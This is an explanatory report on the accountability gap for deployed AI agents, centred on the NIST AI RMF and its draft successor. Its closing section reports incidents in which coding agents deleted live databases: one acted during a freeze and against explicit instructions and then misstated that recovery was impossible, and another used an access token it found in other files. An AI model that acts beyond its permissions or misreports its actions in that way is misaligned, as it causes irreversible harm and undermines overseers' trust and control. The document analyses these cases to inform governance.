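# Do voluntary frameworks such as the NIST AI RMF close the accountability gap for deployed AI agents?

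## What accountability requires and what AI agents change

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, choosing and using tools with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can look up a record, fill in a form, send an email and move money. Many organisations now give agents standing access to mailboxes, databases and payment systems. A 2025 survey of more than 500 technology leaders found that 48% were already deploying or adopting agents, according to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*.

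Those organisations govern their agents largely with voluntary guidance. The best-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A company may adopt all of it, some of it or none. Whether such guidance makes anyone accountable when an agent does harm depends on who is responsible for the agent and what accountability involves.

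### The agent and the parties behind it

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles customer complaints and issues refunds by itself. Suppose an online shop runs one, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent finds the order in the sales database, checks the shop's refund rules, decides that the claim qualifies, instructs the payment system to return £40 and emails the customer. Nobody at the shop reads the exchange unless something goes wrong.

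Four parties were involved in that refund. The developer built the underlying model. The vendor built software around it and sells the result as a customer-service product. The deployer is the shop, which put the agent to work, connected it to the payment system and chose the refund limit. The user is whoever gives the agent its task, in this case the clerk who assigns it the morning's complaints. One firm may fill several of these roles, as when an AI company runs its own agent in its support department. The customer fills none of them and had no say in how the system works.

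The developer and the vendor are separate because an agent is more than a model. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines an agent system as typically at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. Such a system may also contain several sub-agents. A fault can therefore lie in the model, the scaffolding, the shop's settings, or how one sub-agent hands work to the next.

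In law, Better Markets explains, an agent is a person or entity authorised to act for someone else, with a duty to serve that person's interests and the power to bind them. An AI agent is software, so it is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty, but it can still commit its users to contracts. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can stand even if an "electronic agent" made it without human review, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Baker McKenzie points out that this wording leaves courts to decide when attribution is appropriate.

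### Bovens's definition and five conditions

The most useful definition of accountability for this purpose comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

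Scholars had disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, distinguishes accountability from simply providing information. Consequences can include a fine or a ruined reputation, and they need not come from the forum itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to act on it. Transparency alone does not meet his definition, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular body will scrutinise it.

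His subjects were European officials and institutions, and they mostly explain decisions that people took. The shop has to explain a decision that nobody there took. That calls for two additions. Anyone judging the refund needs to know what the agent had permission to do, and the shop cannot justify a payment whose origin it cannot reconstruct. Redress also needs more weight than Bovens gives it. He lists civil remedies among the possible consequences, but a fine paid to a regulator would satisfy his definition and leave the customer £40 short. With those changes his definition yields five conditions:

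1. A named party is answerable. A person or organisation, and not "the system", has to explain what the agent did.
2. The agent's authority has limits. Someone has settled in advance what it may do, for whom and up to what amount.
3. The agent's actions are traceable. Records connect each action to the agent that took it, the instruction behind it and the party that authorised it.
4. An outsider can demand an account. A customer, court, auditor or regulator can put questions and judge the answers.
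5. Failure has consequences, including redress for the people it harmed.

Ordinary employment provides much of what accountability requires without anyone planning it. A clerk who refunds the wrong customer has a name, a job description and a manager, and can usually explain what happened. When an AI agent does the work, somebody has to build a substitute for each of these.

Limits on an agent's authority are hard to settle because the agent's user is not always the person whose permission counts. In an early US case that Baker McKenzie describes, an online marketplace sued the developer of a browser agent that had used customers' accounts to enter password-protected parts of its site. At a preliminary stage, the district court rejected the argument that an agent necessarily inherits its user's authorisation to enter. The court granted an injunction, but it is on hold during an appeal, so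 the question remains open. If the ruling survives, a customer's consent alone will not make an agent's access lawful.

Multi-agent systems also make traceability harder. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* describes a system in which one agent plans a task, another weighs the options and a third transacts. Later agents can treat an early mistake as fact, and it can lead to an irreversible action before any human has reviewed the whole chain. Each agent may have stayed within its own limits.

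### Three kinds of accountability gap

An accountability gap exists when an agent does harm and at least one of the five conditions fails. The term covers three different situations, and people often conflate them when arguing about agents. Suppose the shop's agent pays one customer's refund into a stranger's account.

A responsibility gap exists when nobody has a duty to answer for a harm. When an AI agent used by a shop causes harm, the shop may blame the product, the vendor may blame the model, and the developer may blame the shop's settings, with no legal basis for deciding who is responsible. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* traces the difficulty to tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which it describes as traditionally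 requiring a clear causal link between human intent and the harm. That overstates the requirement, since people can also be liable for carelessness. Corporate Compliance Insights expects courts and regulators to apply a duty-of-care standard to organisations that intended no harm. Causation is the harder problem, because an agent can produce a result that no individual programmed or foresaw.

In a gap of proof, somebody is responsible but the injured person cannot show who. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, warns that even perfect logging may fail to connect a harmful action to whoever is responsible for the agent. A log might record that "agent 4417" sent the payment but not whose agent it was. She therefore asks for identity standards that tie agents to their developers, and for a record at every handoff.

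In a gap of consequence, whoever was behind the agent is known but faces no consequences. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US hacking law, may leave such a gap because it currently covers a person who accesses a computer intentionally. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, investigators may identify whose agent it was and still have no offence to charge. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm raised this problem of intent at a US Senate hearing on rogue agents in autumn 2026.

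Fixing one of these gaps can leave the others open. Better logs do not remove a statute's intent requirement, and a heavy fine does not help a customer who cannot tell which of three firms to sue.

### Voluntary guidance and legal duty

A voluntary framework is published guidance on managing risk that no one is legally obliged to follow unless a law, a contract or a court gives it legal effect. NIST's work on AI has taken this form from the start. National Law Review expects the same of NIST's newer initiative on agent standards, in which NIST would coordinate industry and publish documents that become standards in practice but are not legally binding.

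The successor to the AI RMF does not change this. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of its SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the Trump administration wants to use instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), the draft is still voluntary. It keeps the core recommendations of the 2023 version, and NIST designed it to be easier to use.

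The incident guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA shows how little voluntary guidance requires. It contains ten practices, chiefly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though deployers may use them too. The ninth is to notify the government of an incident, but a company does not break the law merely by failing to follow this practice.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. It comes from statutes and court decisions, and it can bind a company that has never heard of NIST. Risk-management guidance does not create such a duty by itself. The customer whose refund went astray cannot sue the shop simply for skipping a step in the AI RMF. The claim needs a legal basis such as the contract of sale, a consumer-protection rule or the law of negligence. A court might then consider the framework, but only as evidence of what a careful shop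 would have done.

Voluntary arrangements can still produce accountability in Bovens's sense. He accepts that an actor's obligation may be informal or even self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit, but the actor must feel obliged to come forward, and the forum must be able to question and judge. A company that submits its agent to an outside auditor, knowing that it would lose a large client over a bad finding, meets these conditions even if no law requires the audit. Filling in and filing its own risk register would not be enough, because no forum would question or judge the company. Most risk management also happens before anything has gone wrong, while accountability in this narrow sense is mainly retrospective, so a company can prepare diligently for harm and never have to explain to an outsider how it happened.

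### The two positions

Some argue that guidance written for predictable systems cannot govern agents. An organisation can list the ways a fixed program might fail and prepare for each, but an agent chooses its own steps and will sooner or later take one that is not on the list. Solicitors Journal argues that current compliance frameworks have no mechanism for risk spread across several agents, and calls for legal duties to follow from an organisation's choice to let an agent act without prior human review. Participants in a workshop described in IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* also wanted responsibility fixed in advance, for instance through strict liability, which applies even to a party that took reasonable care. Each firm would then know whether it is responsible for the model, the tools or the deployment, and could price the risk.

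Others on this side worry more about the reach of the law than about the content of the guidance. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer uses instructions hidden from the user to make it favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that they fall outside the existing categories of agency law, so courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to hold AI companies accountable for their systems. In CIVICUS's *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), the researcher Caio Machado observes that without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company's own policies.

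The opposing view is that existing law already makes companies answerable, and that flexible guidance has the modest but useful role of showing them how to behave under it. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, said in September 2026 that businesses using agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, as PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports. Ferguson compares an agent to a tool and says that when someone directs a tool to do a job, nobody asks what to do about the tool. California has gone further with a 2025 law that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue about causation, foreseeability and shared fault. For practical guidance, Baker McKenzie cites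 advice from CISA and its partner agencies on human oversight, logging and limiting access to what a task needs, and tells companies to build in such controls before a dispute arises.

Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven defends a version of this second view. In the article that The Regulatory Review summarises, he criticises "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. He would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, and he compares questions about causation to those that medical malpractice law already addresses. He concedes that complex systems, and systems whose benefits go to third parties, raise distinctive liability problems.

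For the shop and its refund agent, the second position is more convincing. The company chose the agent, gave it access to the money and deployed it to its own customers, so blaming the AI is a poor excuse. But much of the support for this position consists of official statements, and much depends on who enforces the law. In 2024 Ferguson dissented from an FTC order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, arguing that the law requires proof of substantial injury. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC has since vacated that order. By October 2026, however, the agency had reportedly opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR over incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. Britain's data-protection regulator said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, notes that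 the regulator's enquiries had so far brought commitments from developers but no penalties or finding of breach, and that the regulator had told the government of technical obstacles to compliance.

The first position becomes stronger as more firms are involved. Srinivasan accepts that humans cannot disclaim responsibility by pointing to an AI's autonomy, but argues that this principle does not establish how a court should divide fault among several developers whose agents combined without direct human authorisation. That division matters a lot in the United States. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but that experts doubt the law those lawsuits would rely on covers rogue agents at all.

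## What the NIST framework asks of an organisation that deploys an agent

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the US Congress ordered NIST to develop the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). Most of what a company would do under it is in the Core, which sets out the four functions. NIST divides these into categories and then into 72 subcategories: 19 under Govern, 18 under Map, 22 under Measure and 13 under Manage. Each subcategory describes, in one or two sentences, an outcome such as having a way to keep an inventory of AI systems.

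NIST states that the Core is not a checklist. Once a company has Govern in place, it can carry out the other functions in any order. The company also sets its own risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will bear to reach its goals. Two shops using the same refund agent could both follow the framework even if one tolerates a dozen misdirected payments a month and the other tolerates none.

### Govern

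The Govern function applies to the whole organisation. The shop might begin with Govern 1.6, which calls for an inventory of AI systems. A register would be enough, with an entry for the refund agent that gives its owner, its vendor, the underlying model and the systems it can reach. However, NIST does not list these fields, so an entry that read only "customer-service assistant" would also count, even though it would not show that the assistant can move money.

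Govern 2 covers the people who manage AI risk. Under Govern 2.1 the shop documents their roles, for instance in a chart naming who reviews the agent's errors and who can suspend it. Under Govern 2.2 it trains them. Under Govern 2.3 its executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of deployment, which a signed approval or a board minute would show. This largely meets the first condition of accountability, a named party who is answerable. If a refund goes wrong, the shop can identify the director who approved the agent, but the customer cannot, because the "accountability structures" in Govern 2 are internal duties and the shop need not give outsiders a name or an answer.

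Govern 3.2 covers the division of work between people and AI systems, including oversight. A policy requiring a clerk to approve every refund above £100 would fit. Govern 1.5 adds periodic reviews at a stated frequency, and Govern 1.7 adds a procedure for retiring systems safely. To retire an agent, the shop has to delete the program, cancel its passwords and access keys, stop its scheduled tasks and find out whether any other agent relies on it.

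Govern 6 covers suppliers. The shop would need a policy on third-party risk, which in practice means terms in the vendor's contract about testing, notice of changes and access to records. It would also need a fallback for failures in high-risk third-party systems, such as a queue of refunds for staff to process by hand. NIST acknowledges that a developer may measure risk differently from the company that deploys its system, and may not disclose how. A policy alone is unlikely to get a small shop better terms from a large vendor.

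A company that wants an outsider to check all this can have auditors certify it against ISO/IEC 42001, a related international standard for managing AI, though certification is also optional. NIST has published a table that matches its subcategories to the standard. The inventory, for example, corresponds to the standard's controls on computing, data and tooling resources.

NIST acknowledges the limits of Govern. It says organisations need suitable accountability mechanisms, roles and incentives, but adds, "Use of the AI RMF alone will not lead to these changes".

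### Map

Map concerns one system and its setting. NIST intends it to give a company enough knowledge to make an initial decision about whether to deploy the system. The shop writes down what the agent is for, who will use it, which laws apply and what effects it might have (Map 1.1). It also records its risk tolerance (Map 1.5) and the likely losses from errors, financial or otherwise (Map 3.2). It estimates how likely and how serious each effect is, using sources such as public incident reports (Map 5.1). A single impact assessment could cover all of these.

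Map 3.3, under which the company specifies and documents the system's "targeted application scope", matters most for an agent. The shop might write that the agent handles refunds of up to £100 on orders from the past 60 days. This is the closest the framework comes to the second condition of accountability, a limit on the agent's authority, but documenting a limit does not enforce it. The shop could complete Map 3.3 while the agent's payment credentials still allowed it to send £10,000 to anyone. Under Map 4.2 the company also identifies its internal controls on the system's components, so a careful shop could record a technical cap there, but NIST does not require one.

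Under Map 3.5, the company defines, assesses and documents how people will supervise the system. The assessment matters because a procedure can look fine on paper but have a problem that only someone watching it in use would find. For example, a shop might require a clerk to approve each refund and then send that clerk 400 refunds an hour, which leaves nine seconds for each.

Other entries are dated. Under Map 2.1, the company defines the tasks its system will support and the methods it will use, such as NIST's examples of classifiers, generative models and recommenders. These all produce output for a person or another program to act on. An agent that acts by itself would need a much longer description, covering its tools, its credentials and the other agents it can call.

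### Measure

Under Measure 1.1, the company chooses ways to measure the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and records which ones it cannot or will not measure. The shop might track how often money reaches the wrong account and how often the agent breaks the refund rules because of a dishonest message. Measure 2.3 calls for evidence from conditions similar to those of real use. For an agent, that means testing on a copy of the shop's systems with invented customers and no real money. Measure 2.6 covers safety, including whether the system can fail safely. Measure 2.7 covers security, for which a report from testers who hid instructions in customers' emails would be suitable evidence.

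Measure covers testing before launch, and under Measure 2.4 the company also monitors the behaviour of the system and its components in production. Logs, alerts and a person on duty to read them would meet this. But NIST does not specify what to monitor, and for agents the choice makes a great difference. If an agent refunded every customer, a shop that recorded each payment would soon notice, while one that tracked only average customer satisfaction might miss the problem because the refunds kept its scores high.

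The Measure function also gives outsiders a limited role. Regular assessments under Measure 1.3 involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, so a colleague from another department is enough. Measure 3.3 is more useful to the customer because it covers a process through which users and affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes. A web form would be enough if it reached an employee who could reverse the agent's decisions. The company still designs the process and decides the appeal, so this does not meet the fourth condition, which requires an outsider who can demand an account and judge it.

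### Manage

In the Manage function, the company acts on what it has learned. Under Manage 1.1 it decides whether deployment should go ahead, and under Manage 1.3 it plans whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each high-priority risk. Accepting a risk is awkward when somebody else bears it. The shop may accept a one in 1,000 chance of paying the wrong person, but the customer waits for the money when that happens. Under Manage 1.4 the company documents the risks that remain for users and for anyone who acquires the system, but the customer with the cracked kettle may be neither.

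Under Manage 2.4, the company needs a way to disengage or switch off a system whose results do not match its intended use, and people who know it is their job to do so. The shop could show a named person on call, a working switch and the record of a drill. An agent may be halfway through a task when somebody stops it, so the drill should cover payments it has already ordered and work it has handed to other agents. NIST also advises stopping development and deployment safely where severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, until the organisation can manage the risk. The organisation itself judges when that point has come.

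Manage 3 also covers third parties, because the pre-trained model inside a product can change. If the vendor replaces the model, the shop has a different agent, and its old test results may no longer apply. The shop could address this by regularly monitoring the vendor's releases and setting a rule for when to repeat tests.

Under Manage 4.1, the company should have a monitoring plan after launch that includes appeals, human override, incident response and recovery. Under Manage 4.3, it should tell the relevant parties, including affected communities, about incidents and errors. An entry in an incident log and an email to the customer whose refund went wrong would be enough to meet Manage 4.3. The framework sets no deadline for the email, and no subcategory calls for the company to pay the customer back. The Core provides less for consequences than for any of the other four conditions of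 accountability.

Newer guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers incidents in more detail. Its ten practices span preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and include securing the monitors, keeping evidence and checking containment before an agent resumes work. The agencies also define a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards, without being told to by the operator or an attacker. An agent that found a way around its £100 cap could qualify, but one that misread an account number probably would not, even though the customer loses the same £40.

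The division of work between the parties remains unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May 2026 meeting with more than 400 participants. It lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. An organisation that follows Manage 4 therefore still has to agree with its vendor on who investigates, who keeps the logs and who tells the customer.

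### Testing a system that chooses its own steps

Critics argue that NIST wrote the AI RMF for predictable systems. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks, including the AI RMF, with the technical documentation of six agent developers. Osmond and Jego object first to NIST's definition of an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that can, for given objectives, generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. NIST adds that such systems operate with "varying levels of autonomy".

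Osmond and Jego consider this a mistake about what an agent is. An ordinary model takes an input and produces an output once. In an agent, software runs the model in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out with a tool, and the model uses the result to propose the next action. On their account, autonomy comes from this structure and is not an adjustable setting. The machinery around the model is what needs governing, such as its standing instructions, its permissions to call other services, the isolation of its environment and the code that drives the loop.

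They are right about the machinery, but the definition is less of an obstacle than they suggest. A decision to refund £40 influences a real environment, so the refund agent is an AI system in NIST's sense. Levels of autonomy are also real. The shop can have a clerk approve every refund, only those above £50, or none, without changing the agent's code, and its choice affects the risk and who can explain a bad payment. But a reader can't tell from "high autonomy" which tools the agent has.

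Osmond and Jego's objection to testing is stronger. NIST relies heavily on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). They argue that traditional TEVV compares a fixed output with a known correct answer, and cannot reliably validate a system that works out a different series of actions each time. Some of NIST's wording supports them. NIST borrows a definition of accuracy as closeness to true or accepted values, which suits a system that reads number plates. But a test that checked only the final payment would pass the refund agent even if it had looked through the records of 50 other customers before returning the right sum to the right person.

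Simple arithmetic shows the size of the problem. Suppose the agent has 12 tools, among them order search, address change, payment and email, and takes six steps, with any tool possible at each step. The number of ordered sequences is

12 × 12 × 12 × 12 × 12 × 12 = 12^6 = 2,985,984

or about 3 million. At one test a second, trying each sequence once would take nearly 35 days. That would still leave out differences in what the customer wrote, how much money was involved and what the database returned. With eight steps the total rises to about 430 million.

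Nobody tests ordinary software exhaustively either. Even a simple chatbot can receive far more than 3 million possible messages, and most of the agent's 3 million sequences are nonsense that it would never try, so testers work from samples. If the shop ran 3,000 realistic cases and saw no misdirected payment, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) would give it 95% confidence that the true rate was below one in 1,000. An agent that made 20,000 refunds a month could still misdirect up to 20 of them. That bound would hold only while real customers resembled the test cases and the vendor did not change the model.

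Unlike single-output systems, agents can also accumulate errors across steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, an agent completes a six-step task without error only about 94% of the time. In practice, one error often leads to another. Testing each tool separately therefore overstates the agent's reliability, so the shop has to test whole tasks, from the customer's message to the payment.

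The framework is still useful for agents, and Osmond and Jego go too far when they call it "structurally inadequate" for auditing them. NIST warns in the same document that laboratory measurements may differ from risks in real use, and it recommends real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene or shut a system down. Measure 2.4 and Manage 2.4 address failures that testing missed, and are probably more valuable for an agent than for the classifiers NIST had in mind. However, the Core does not specify which tasks the shop should test, how many times to test them, what to log or how fast the shutdown switch must work.

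### Outcomes, profiles and methods

NIST left methods out on purpose. It designed the framework for organisations of every size and sector, so the framework sets outcomes and leaves the methods to other documents. A companion Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory, and profiles adapt the functions to a particular use, sector or technology. This approach has kept the framework usable since its publication in January 2023. Its wording on monitoring systems in production predates most commercial agents but still applies to them, whereas a precise test for 2023 chatbots would now be of little use.

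Generality has a drawback, which an example from the audit firm Eticas illustrates. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) follows one risk, the leaking of personal data, from its name in a framework to a graded result. It uses published tests of an early version of GPT-4, in which researchers placed email addresses in the model's context and counted how often it revealed them. The model revealed them in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of a leak, 51% when it contained one, and 84% when it contained three.

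Under Measure 2.10, a company examines and documents its system's privacy risk. A company that ran only the mildest of these tests and reported 0% could mark this outcome as achieved, and so could a company that ran all three and found 84%. The model is long out of date, but the spread shows how much the result depends on which tests a company runs, a choice the framework leaves open. That choice also matters legally, because some US state laws reward companies for following the framework.

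Profiles ought to narrow that choice. NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024 names 12 risks that generative models create or worsen, and suggests more than 200 actions to address them. Many of the risks concern a model's output, including false statements, hateful content and copyright breaches. Others are more relevant to agents, such as information security, over-reliance on AI and faults in third-party components. But a company could work through the profile and still have no test for whether its agent will take an action that nobody authorised.

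NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (preliminary draft, December 2025) takes the same approach to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many companies already use. It goes through that framework's outcomes and adds guidelines for AI. So the reply is sound in principle, but it works only where somebody has written a profile for the system in question, and profiles appear more slowly than the products they cover.

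Many lists of AI risks already existed when agents arrived. Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite a count of at least 74 AI risk taxonomies, nearly all of which name risks without showing how to test for them. Their own taxonomy has 70 risk subcategories in 21 groups and ten broad categories, and they map it to 18 outside frameworks. They regard 32 of the 70 subcategories as established. They match the leaking of personal data to counterparts in seven frameworks and grade each match as exact, close or narrow. They grade the match with the Generative AI Profile as close and the one with the EU's AI Act as narrow.

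Eticas reports a "structural governance gap" for agents. Its taxonomy gives agentic AI its own top-level category, but the major regulations came before companies deployed agents in large numbers. Agents therefore get little coverage by name. The phrase "agent exceeds its authority" does not appear in AI RMF 1.0, for example, though Manage 2.4 applies to any system that departs from its intended use. Eticas sells audits and keeps most of its detailed test methods private, so it has a commercial reason to stress what the public frameworks lack. Its diagnosis still agrees with the arithmetic above, in that the general outcomes exist but tests specific to agents are scarce.

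### The draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0

The draft successor that NIST released on 9 December 2026 is still voluntary and keeps the four functions and 72 subcategories. According to gHale, NIST drew on more than three years of feedback from users and made the draft compatible with version 1.0, so existing users should not have to change their activities much. Comments are open until 8 February 2027.

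The main change for the refund shop is the draft's new focus on agentic and generative systems, which partly addresses the complaint that NIST folded agents into a general definition. The draft also clarifies organisations' roles and activities in managing AI risk, which matters when a developer, a vendor and a deployer might each expect another to act. It ties the functions more closely to the stages of a system's life and puts more emphasis on risk management as a way to gain the benefits of AI.

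The revision is unlikely to change much about permissions and monitoring. It keeps the same number of subcategories and comes with a promise of little extra work, which would be hard to combine with a demanding new outcome on what an agent may access or what a company must log. A company that wants to limit its agent's access will probably still do so under general entries such as application scope and internal controls. The revision makes the framework easier to apply to agents, but companies still judge their own performance.

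Politics also shaped the revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Govern 3.2, on human oversight, is one of the entries most relevant to agents. The instruction could affect it because version 1.0 places it in a category about workforce diversity. The total is still 72 entries, which suggests that NIST reworded or replaced entries rather than simply deleting them.

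### Agent standards and security controls

More specific material may come from NIST's other work. On 17 February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the centre's plans to support industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, encourage open-source protocols that let agents work together, and advance research on agent security and identity.

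The initiative's stated purpose is to encourage businesses to adopt agents. NIST worries that without confidence in agents' reliability and common ways for them to connect, the market will fragment and businesses will hold back. The initiative could still improve accountability. For example, if agents from different vendors recorded their actions in the same format, an investigator could follow a refund from one system to the next. But the initiative's aims do not include compensation or liability.

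So far the initiative has mostly gathered opinions and information. NIST took responses on agent security until 9 March and on agent identity until 2 April, and planned listening sessions from April on what holds back adoption in particular sectors. The Technology Policy Institute's summary of the security responses, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), reports that respondents rejected the idea that a company can rely on the model to refuse a harmful instruction, citing attacks that beat existing defences more than 90% of the time. The shop would need a barrier outside the model, such as a payment system that blocks any refund above £100 whatever the agent requests.

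In the autumn, NIST added *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) to a series on how agents identify themselves and obtain authorisation. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agentic systems and defences against them, with comments due by 18 December. The draft is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary. A security team could use it now to plan the tests under Measure 2.7, though classifying attacks does not establish how many an agent must withstand before a company deploys it.

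The planned control overlays would be the most concrete of these documents. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, covering matters such as access rights and audit records. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI, including separate ones for single agents and multi-agent systems. They were still in development when NIST scheduled a workshop update on them for 14 January 2026.

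Federal agencies already have to apply SP 800-53 controls to their own systems. An overlay would be voluntary for the shop, as the AI RMF is, but it would give an auditor something definite to check. Under Map 3.3, the auditor can confirm that the shop wrote down a £100 limit. If the overlay included a suitable access control, the auditor could also test whether the agent's credentials enforce that limit.

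## Why fixed permissions do not bound what an agent does

A company can go further than the AI RMF asks and build its agent's limits into the agent's credentials. That is better than writing them in a policy, but companies usually do it with static permissions, which are access rights fixed at setup that don't change with the task. An agent can stay within them all and still lose the company a great deal of money.

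### How access control works for staff and software

When a clerk joins an accounts department, an administrator gives her a role, such as "accounts-payable clerk", with a set of permissions, rather than deciding invoice by invoice what she may open. Each time she tries to open a record, the software checks who she is (authentication) and then whether her role permits the action (authorisation).

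A payroll program that runs at night cannot log in as a person, so an administrator creates a service account for it. With each request, the program presents an access token, a string of characters that works like a key. A token can have scopes, each permitting one kind of action, such as reading files or sending email. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an ordinary email scope does not specify the recipient, the task or the person who asked for it.

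Such broad rights are tolerable when people can foresee how the holder will use them. The clerk may be able to edit every supplier's record, but she edits only the few her work requires, and she would lose her job for abusing the rest. The payroll program follows its code, which a reviewer can read before anyone runs it. According to *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), the main difference between traditional software and agents is that the software's logic determines its path in advance, while an agent works out part of its path as it runs.

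An agent therefore has a program's credentials but is less predictable than a program. Security specialists have long recommended least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. This rule is hard to apply to an agent that does many different tasks, because an administrator who sets its permissions once has to grant everything any of those tasks might need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that companies accepted the same compromise for staff because nobody could reset a person's access for each task.

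### Forty payments that pass every check

At a hypothetical company, the accounts-payable agent has permission to read supplier email, edit supplier records and release payments of up to $10,000. Managers approved each permission separately and for a sensible reason. Invoices arrive by email, the company wanted to correct some old supplier addresses, and suppliers complained when small payments waited for a signature.

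One morning an email arrives that appears to come from a regular supplier and gives new bank details. The email is false. The agent reads it, replaces the account number in the supplier's record and pays the 40 invoices that the company owes the supplier, each for $9,500:

40 × $9,500 = $380,000

The agent passed all 42 of the company's access checks: one for the email, one for the record and 40 for the payments. Nobody stole a password, and no payment exceeded $10,000. The invoices were genuine, so the accounts would look correct until the supplier asked for its money.

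Accountants guard against this with separation of duties. The person who maintains supplier records does not release payments, so a fraudster has to corrupt or deceive two people. The company would probably have refused to give one clerk all three rights, but it gave them to the agent because each request came up separately and looked harmless.

Splitting the work between two agents would not necessarily help. If the payment agent takes the account number from the record the other agent has just changed, it will still pay the thief. A second employee is useful because she may remember the supplier or call it. The company needs an independent source of information, which a second set of credentials does not provide.

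Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, treats this kind of harm, which comes from a combination of authorised actions rather than from any single one, as characteristic of agents. Information can combine in the same way. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that can see someone's calendar, location, email and contacts, and can infer relationships that cannot be seen in any one of the four. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for risky combinations across all of a company's agents at the design stage. That check would have caught the accounts-payable agent if somebody had listed "edit bank details" and "release payments" as a dangerous pair.

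### Excess, inherited and outdated rights

Many agents have more access than their work requires. *PRISM* (2026) reports that mainstream systems grant access once, at the start of a session, and offer the agent every tool on the servers it connects to. This avoids later decisions about access, but it means a mistake can affect anything those tools can reach.

For example, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", after explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The freeze evidently did not remove the agent's access to the database, so the command worked.

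The agent's messages also wrongly stated that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin recovered it himself, although OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) lists the loss as permanent. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced better rollback, a planning-only mode and automatic separation of development databases from live ones. Separating the databases is the most useful of these changes because it works even when the agent does not follow its instructions.

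Something similar happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. A coding agent running in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a credential problem during a routine task. It looked through other files, found an access token and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

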